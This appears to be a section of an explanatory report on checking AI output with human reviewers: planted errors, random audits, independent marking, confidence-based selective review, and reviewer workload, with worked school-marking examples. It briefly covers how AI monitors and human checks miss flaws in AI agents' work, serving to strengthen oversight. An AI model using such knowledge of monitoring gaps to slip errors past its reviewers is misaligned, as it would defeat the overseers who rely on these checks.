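Because the law sets no minimum detection rate, an organisation has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It can plant errors in the cases they review or audit a sample of what they passed. It can also change how the review works, for example by hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has formed a view, or by sending reviewers only the doubtful cases.

### Planted errors

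Many airports already plant errors routinely. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then records whether the security screener reports it. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback that real threats almost never provide, and the airport can measure each screener's detection rate. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

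*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. The researchers also had 51 screeners from that airport rate 600 of the images with planted threats. About 34% of the images looked unrealistic, for example because a threat seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would leave it. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with a bag or suitcase.

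Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates the share of real threats the screeners would catch. Detection rates for planted threats can still help an airport compare its screeners, because those who catch more of them also do better in a certification test. Riz à Porta and colleagues did not test whether TIP improves the detection of real threats. Wolfe's laboratory experiments with bursts of common targets suggest that it could, but with more false alarms.

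A school could do something similar with 20 answers that examiners have already marked. It would give each one a wrong AI mark, mix them with the 600 new answers, and remove them before releasing the results. Suppose a reviewer who doesn't know about the planted errors catches 12 of them, along with 18 real errors. Then

*h* ≈ 12/20 = 60%, and the number of real errors ≈ 18/0.6 = 30.

About 12 real errors therefore remain in the batch, and the exam board in the first example could not have known this from its flags alone.

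With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for *h* runs from 39% to 78%, so the batch could have contained from 23 to 47 real errors, with 5 to 29 still in it. The full uncertainty is somewhat wider because luck also affects how many real errors the reviewer finds. If the school planted 100 errors and the reviewer caught 60, the range for real errors would narrow to 26 to 36. But the reviewer would have 100 more answers to check, and more than one answer in six would have a wrong mark.

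The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewer catches 60% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, the 18 real errors caught are out of 45, so 27 wrong marks remain instead of the estimated 12. Planted errors can easily end up too obvious, because obvious errors are the easiest to invent.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A school that planted only false statements would not learn how well its reviewers notice missing information. Litvak also says nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. A school could make its planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes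 that past audits found in the AI's marking, although these would not include mistakes the auditors missed.

Planted errors can also change how the reviewer behaves. The next table applies the earlier model of a rational reviewer to a reviewer who knows the batch includes 20 planted errors and takes them as seriously as real ones.

| Real error rate | Planted errors | Detection rate | False alarms | Real errors passed |
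|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 60% | 57 | 12 |
| 5% | 20 | 72% | 98 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 0 | 21% | 5 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 20 | 55% | 48 | 2.7 |

At an error rate of 1%, planting errors more than doubles the detection rate, but the reviewer catches only about two more real errors and raises 43 more false alarms. If a senior marker settles each false alarm correctly in a minute, each extra error caught takes about 20 minutes of the senior marker's time. If the reviewer's mark replaces the AI's, the extra suspicion does more harm than good if more than two of those 43 changes are wrong. The school also can't assume that a detection rate measured with planted errors will hold in batches without them.

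When software screens the output first, some errors never reach a human reviewer. To include these errors in the measurement, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that an AI company plant flaws across all the work its AI agents do and report the share that neither AI monitors nor people catch.

The company should also check whether anyone fixes the flaws. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed 95 failed agent runs. In 31% of them, something flagged a deviation, but the response never removed it. A test should therefore count an error as caught only when someone has corrected it. Because the sample contained only failures, it doesn't show how often flags lead to a correction.

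### Random audits

In a random audit, another examiner re-marks a random sample of answers after the review, without seeing the existing marks. The examiner is looking for real errors, so the audit doesn't depend on how realistic the planted ones are.

If the examiner re-marks 60 of the 600 answers and finds no errors, the error rate could still be about 5%. The rule of three puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval at roughly 3/*n* when a sample of *n* contains no errors. If 5% of marks were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The examiner would have to re-mark 300 answers and find no errors to bring the limit down to 1%.

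A small sample can easily miss rare errors. If six of the 600 answers have a wrong mark, each has a 90% chance of falling outside a sample of 60, and the sample misses all six about 53% of the time. Even if 12 wrong marks remain, as in the original example, it misses all of them 28% of the time.

Audit results can be combined over time. Five clean audits of 60 answers each are as good as one of 300, provided that the AI, the type of question and the reviewers have stayed the same. A software update to the AI partway through would mean starting the count again.

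Auditors miss errors too. If they catch only 60% of the wrong marks in their sample, the limit after 60 answers in which they find no errors rises from 5% to about 8%. They may also disagree with a mark that another competent examiner would defend, so the school needs to decide in advance how large a difference counts as an error.

AI could reduce the number of answers that people have to re-mark. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes how to calculate the number of human ratings needed for a chosen level of precision when researchers also use AI ratings. Combining the two seems more promising for estimating an average than for finding rare mistakes, which a second AI might also make. The paper keeps expert ratings as the standard for judgements that involve values.

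The school must also decide what to do when an audit finds a wrong mark. One wrong mark in a sample of 60 suggests about ten in the whole batch, so correcting only that one would leave about nine students with the wrong mark. The school could instead re-mark the whole batch whenever an audit finds an error. If six of the 600 marks were wrong, that rule would lead to a full re-mark 47% of the time.

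### Judging before seeing the AI's mark

A reviewer who marks the answer before seeing the AI's mark can't be influenced by it. In blind double marking, two examiners mark the same work separately and compare the results, and an AI can replace one of them. Massachusetts already has a computer and a person each score every grade 10 essay.

Independent marking reveals many hidden errors as disagreements. Suppose the AI gets 5% of the 600 marks wrong and the teacher gets 10% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. The AI and the teacher will both be wrong on about 3 answers, and exactly one of them will be wrong on about 84. If a third marker settles every disagreement correctly, at most about 3 wrong marks remain, compared with 12 under the original check. In practice their errors may be related, since a long and fluent essay can mislead both the AI and a hurried teacher.

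In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, so judging first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

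Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found a clearer benefit in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people. They tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as asking for their own decision first. Overall, people over-relied on the AI less with these designs than when they were simply shown its suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a school that lets teachers choose their favourite interface may get a less effective check.

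The experts who rated teaching videos for Dong and colleagues also gave their own ratings before seeing the AI's. They revised few of these ratings after seeing a planted error, and the researchers count 17% of those revisions as misdirected. That would be only about 11 of 312 ratings, which suggests that people seldom abandon a judgement they have already recorded. But no group saw the AI's scores first, so rating first may not be the reason.

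Recording a provisional answer did not slow down the radiologists in Fogliato's study, perhaps because they had to read the X-ray either way. It would slow down a teacher who would otherwise just check the AI's marks quickly. If marking an answer takes three minutes and checking the AI's mark takes one, marking all 600 answers before seeing the AI's marks would take 30 hours instead of 10, as long as marking them without AI. Doing this for a random 60 answers would take three hours and could also serve as the audit.

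A simpler option is to have reviewers select a label from the scoring rubric instead of approving or rejecting the AI's label, as in the software *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes. This could help because agreeing and disagreeing then take about the same effort, and Beck's participants rejected fewer values when they had to type a correction. But the screen still shows the AI's suggestion, so reviewers can still base their choice on it.

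### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Selective review saves time by having people check only some of the output, usually cases where the AI reports low confidence. How much time it saves depends on how well the reported confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a clinician would review any verdict whose confidence fell below a threshold. The researchers used half of the cases to choose the threshold for each system and the other half to test it.

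If the AI handles a share *s* of the cases alone and gets a share *a* of them right, and a share *r* of the reviewed cases ends up right, then overall reliability is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that *r* was 90% rather than having clinicians review the cases. The table shows how much review six of the systems needed to meet a reliability target of 76% under that assumption.

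| System | Right with no review | Wrong among its most confident half | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 16.3% | 21.3% |
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 16.9% | 22.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 16.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 23.9% | 67.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 25.5% | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. An organisation that chose between them on accuracy alone would miss this difference. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold met the target without sending every case to a person.

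Selective review gives reviewers more reason to keep looking for errors, because a larger share of the verdicts they see are wrong. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the test cases as on the others, a little over half of the verdicts it sent to people were wrong, compared with 27% overall.

The assumed 90% reviewer accuracy may still be too high. A reviewer who caught 60% of those wrong verdicts and wrongly changed 10% of the right ones would leave only about 74% of the reviewed cases right. Sonnet 5 would still meet the target, because its reviewers would have to get at least 68% right. Another system, GPT-5.6-Luna, would miss the target because its reviewers would have to get 89% right.

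The target was also modest, since it allowed almost one verdict in four to be wrong. At a target of 85% accuracy, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people. No arrangement could be more than 90% accurate, because the researchers assumed reviewers would get one case in ten wrong.

Confident errors escape because nobody reviews them. For Sonnet 5, about 43 of the 264 verdicts accepted without review were wrong, compared with 11 of the 111 that people would have reviewed. Roughly four fifths of the remaining errors would therefore never have reached a reviewer, however careful.

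Such errors arise because the mistake that makes an answer wrong can also make it look certain. An AI that misses the word "not" in a student's handwriting may read a clear sentence with the opposite meaning. The Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones among those cases. Auditing a random sample of the confident cases can help estimate how many are wrong.

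Disagreement between several AI systems can also signal an error. When Litvak pooled the findings of all the AI reviewers, they caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, while the best one alone caught 71. But he did not measure false alarms, so people might have to work through many mistaken warnings. The systems can also share a weakness, as the three essay-marking models did when they all pulled marks towards the middle.

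A school can also choose which marks to check by how much harm an error would do. Suppose a mark on a grade boundary has a 3% chance of being wrong and an error would cost the student £2,000, while a mark in the middle of a grade has a 20% chance of being wrong and an error would cost £50. The expected harm is £60 for the boundary mark and £10 for the other, so the boundary mark should be checked first even though the AI is more confident about it. This method still misses large errors when the AI's mark is far from a boundary, such as a comfortable pass for an essay that should have failed.

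### The reviewer's job

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with marking experience had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had marked, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They later described this as inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless.

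The participants then designed an interface they would prefer. All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers so that they could focus on the important ones, such as those with zero or full marks, or those just below the pass mark. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark, because it encouraged them to go back to marking everything. One group separated finding errors from fixing them, and others added reminders to take a break or to stop after a set time.

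These changes might make the job more bearable without making the check more effective. The study analysed people's experiences and designs, so it doesn't show whether any of the designs would help them catch more errors. Marking every answer is slow but is the approach most likely to reveal a hidden error, and 15 seconds an answer was too little time for it. One participant preferred to look for marks that were too low because "too many points do not hurt the student". That made the work feel worthwhile, but it would miss marks that were too high, which can deprive another applicant of a university place.

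The other study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' chats with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and they didn't know whether their comments changed anything. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

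After two months the researchers added six features to the software. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing examples with each other. They also liked receiving comments on their feedback and seeing the assistant's behaviour change in response to it, but wanted both more often. They still doubted whether the work mattered. The evidence is limited, because the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks and the researchers did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

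The filter could also cause reviewers to miss errors, because tutors used it to find the most interesting conversations and an error may be in a dull one. A school could let reviewers choose part of their workload and assign the rest at random.

The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed that their own judgement of the same behaviour had differed between two chats. The researchers argue that no interface can solve this, because someone has to decide what counts as correct and take responsibility for that decision. In marking, a detailed mark scheme partly settles what counts as correct.

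Neither study tested a workload limit, but a school can calculate one from the time a proper check takes. If each answer takes a minute, a teacher with two hours a day can check 120 answers, so 600 answers take five days. If the school needs the results in two days, it needs three teachers. Otherwise it has to send fewer answers for review and admit that nobody has checked the rest. A limit prevents the school from meeting the deadline by cutting each check to 20 seconds.

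Reviewers also need to hear about the errors they missed. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney recommends planting errors and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. The article gives no results from firms that have tried this.

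Feedback should still help, because reviewers who never hear about the errors they missed can underestimate the error rate. The school should separate planted errors from real ones when it reports back, or reviewers will think the AI is worse than it is.

Coney also proposes naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for errors that others have missed. This gives one person a clear duty to doubt the AI, but colleagues might then check less carefully because they expect the skeptic to find the mistakes.

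### Matching the method to the problem

When errors are rare, planting errors and selecting the cases where the AI is least confident both help, because they increase the share of errors among the cases a reviewer sees. Selecting by confidence is better if the AI's confidence has been a good predictor of its accuracy on past work, since it also saves time. If the AI is equally confident about its right and wrong answers, planted errors are more useful, because selecting by confidence does little to find errors.

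Neither method makes a hidden error easier to see once the reviewer is looking at it. That requires comparing the output with its source, either by judging first or by re-marking a sample. Explanations can shorten the comparison if each claim links to evidence the reviewer can check, but they don't show what the AI left out.

When ownership is unclear, a new tool helps less than a management decision about who checks each batch, who sets the time allowed, and who defines what counts as an error. Holding reviewers accountable for outcomes can work only if audits reveal those outcomes.

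Because wrong marks can harm third parties, a school should choose which cases to check by how much an error would harm the student, and its audits should look for marks that are too high as well as too low. If the school penalises missed errors, it should base the penalty on audits or planted errors rather than complaints, because most students with a wrong mark never complain.

### When to remove the reviewer or the AI

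Sometimes the best way to improve a check is to stop doing it. A review does net harm when it spoils more correct marks than it rescues wrong ones, which happens when

*f* × (1 − *p*) × *w* > *h* × *p*,

where *w* is the share of false alarms that end in a wrong mark. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors, raises false alarms on 10% of correct marks, and turns one false alarm in five into a wrong mark. This reviewer does net harm once the AI's error rate falls below about 3.2%. Before removing the reviewer, the school could have a senior marker settle the flags, which lowers *w*.

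Human review may not be worth the time if errors are rare and do little damage, even if the review does some good. For example, a school could release weekly quiz marks without review, tell students that an AI marked the quiz, and keep a random audit and a simple way to appeal. Ofqual's rules would prevent an exam board in England from doing this for final marks.

Removing the AI makes sense when checking its output properly takes nearly as long as doing the work without it. Patrick Hall of George Washington University described to American Banker a hypothetical AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying. An AI's essay mark saves a lecturer little time if checking it properly means marking the essay again, and seeing the AI's mark first may pull the lecturer's own mark towards it.

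The lecturer could instead mark the essay first and use the AI as a second marker, looking again only when the two marks differ by more than an agreed amount. This saves no marking time, but a wrong AI mark reaches the student only if the lecturer defers to it on the second look or had already made the same mistake.
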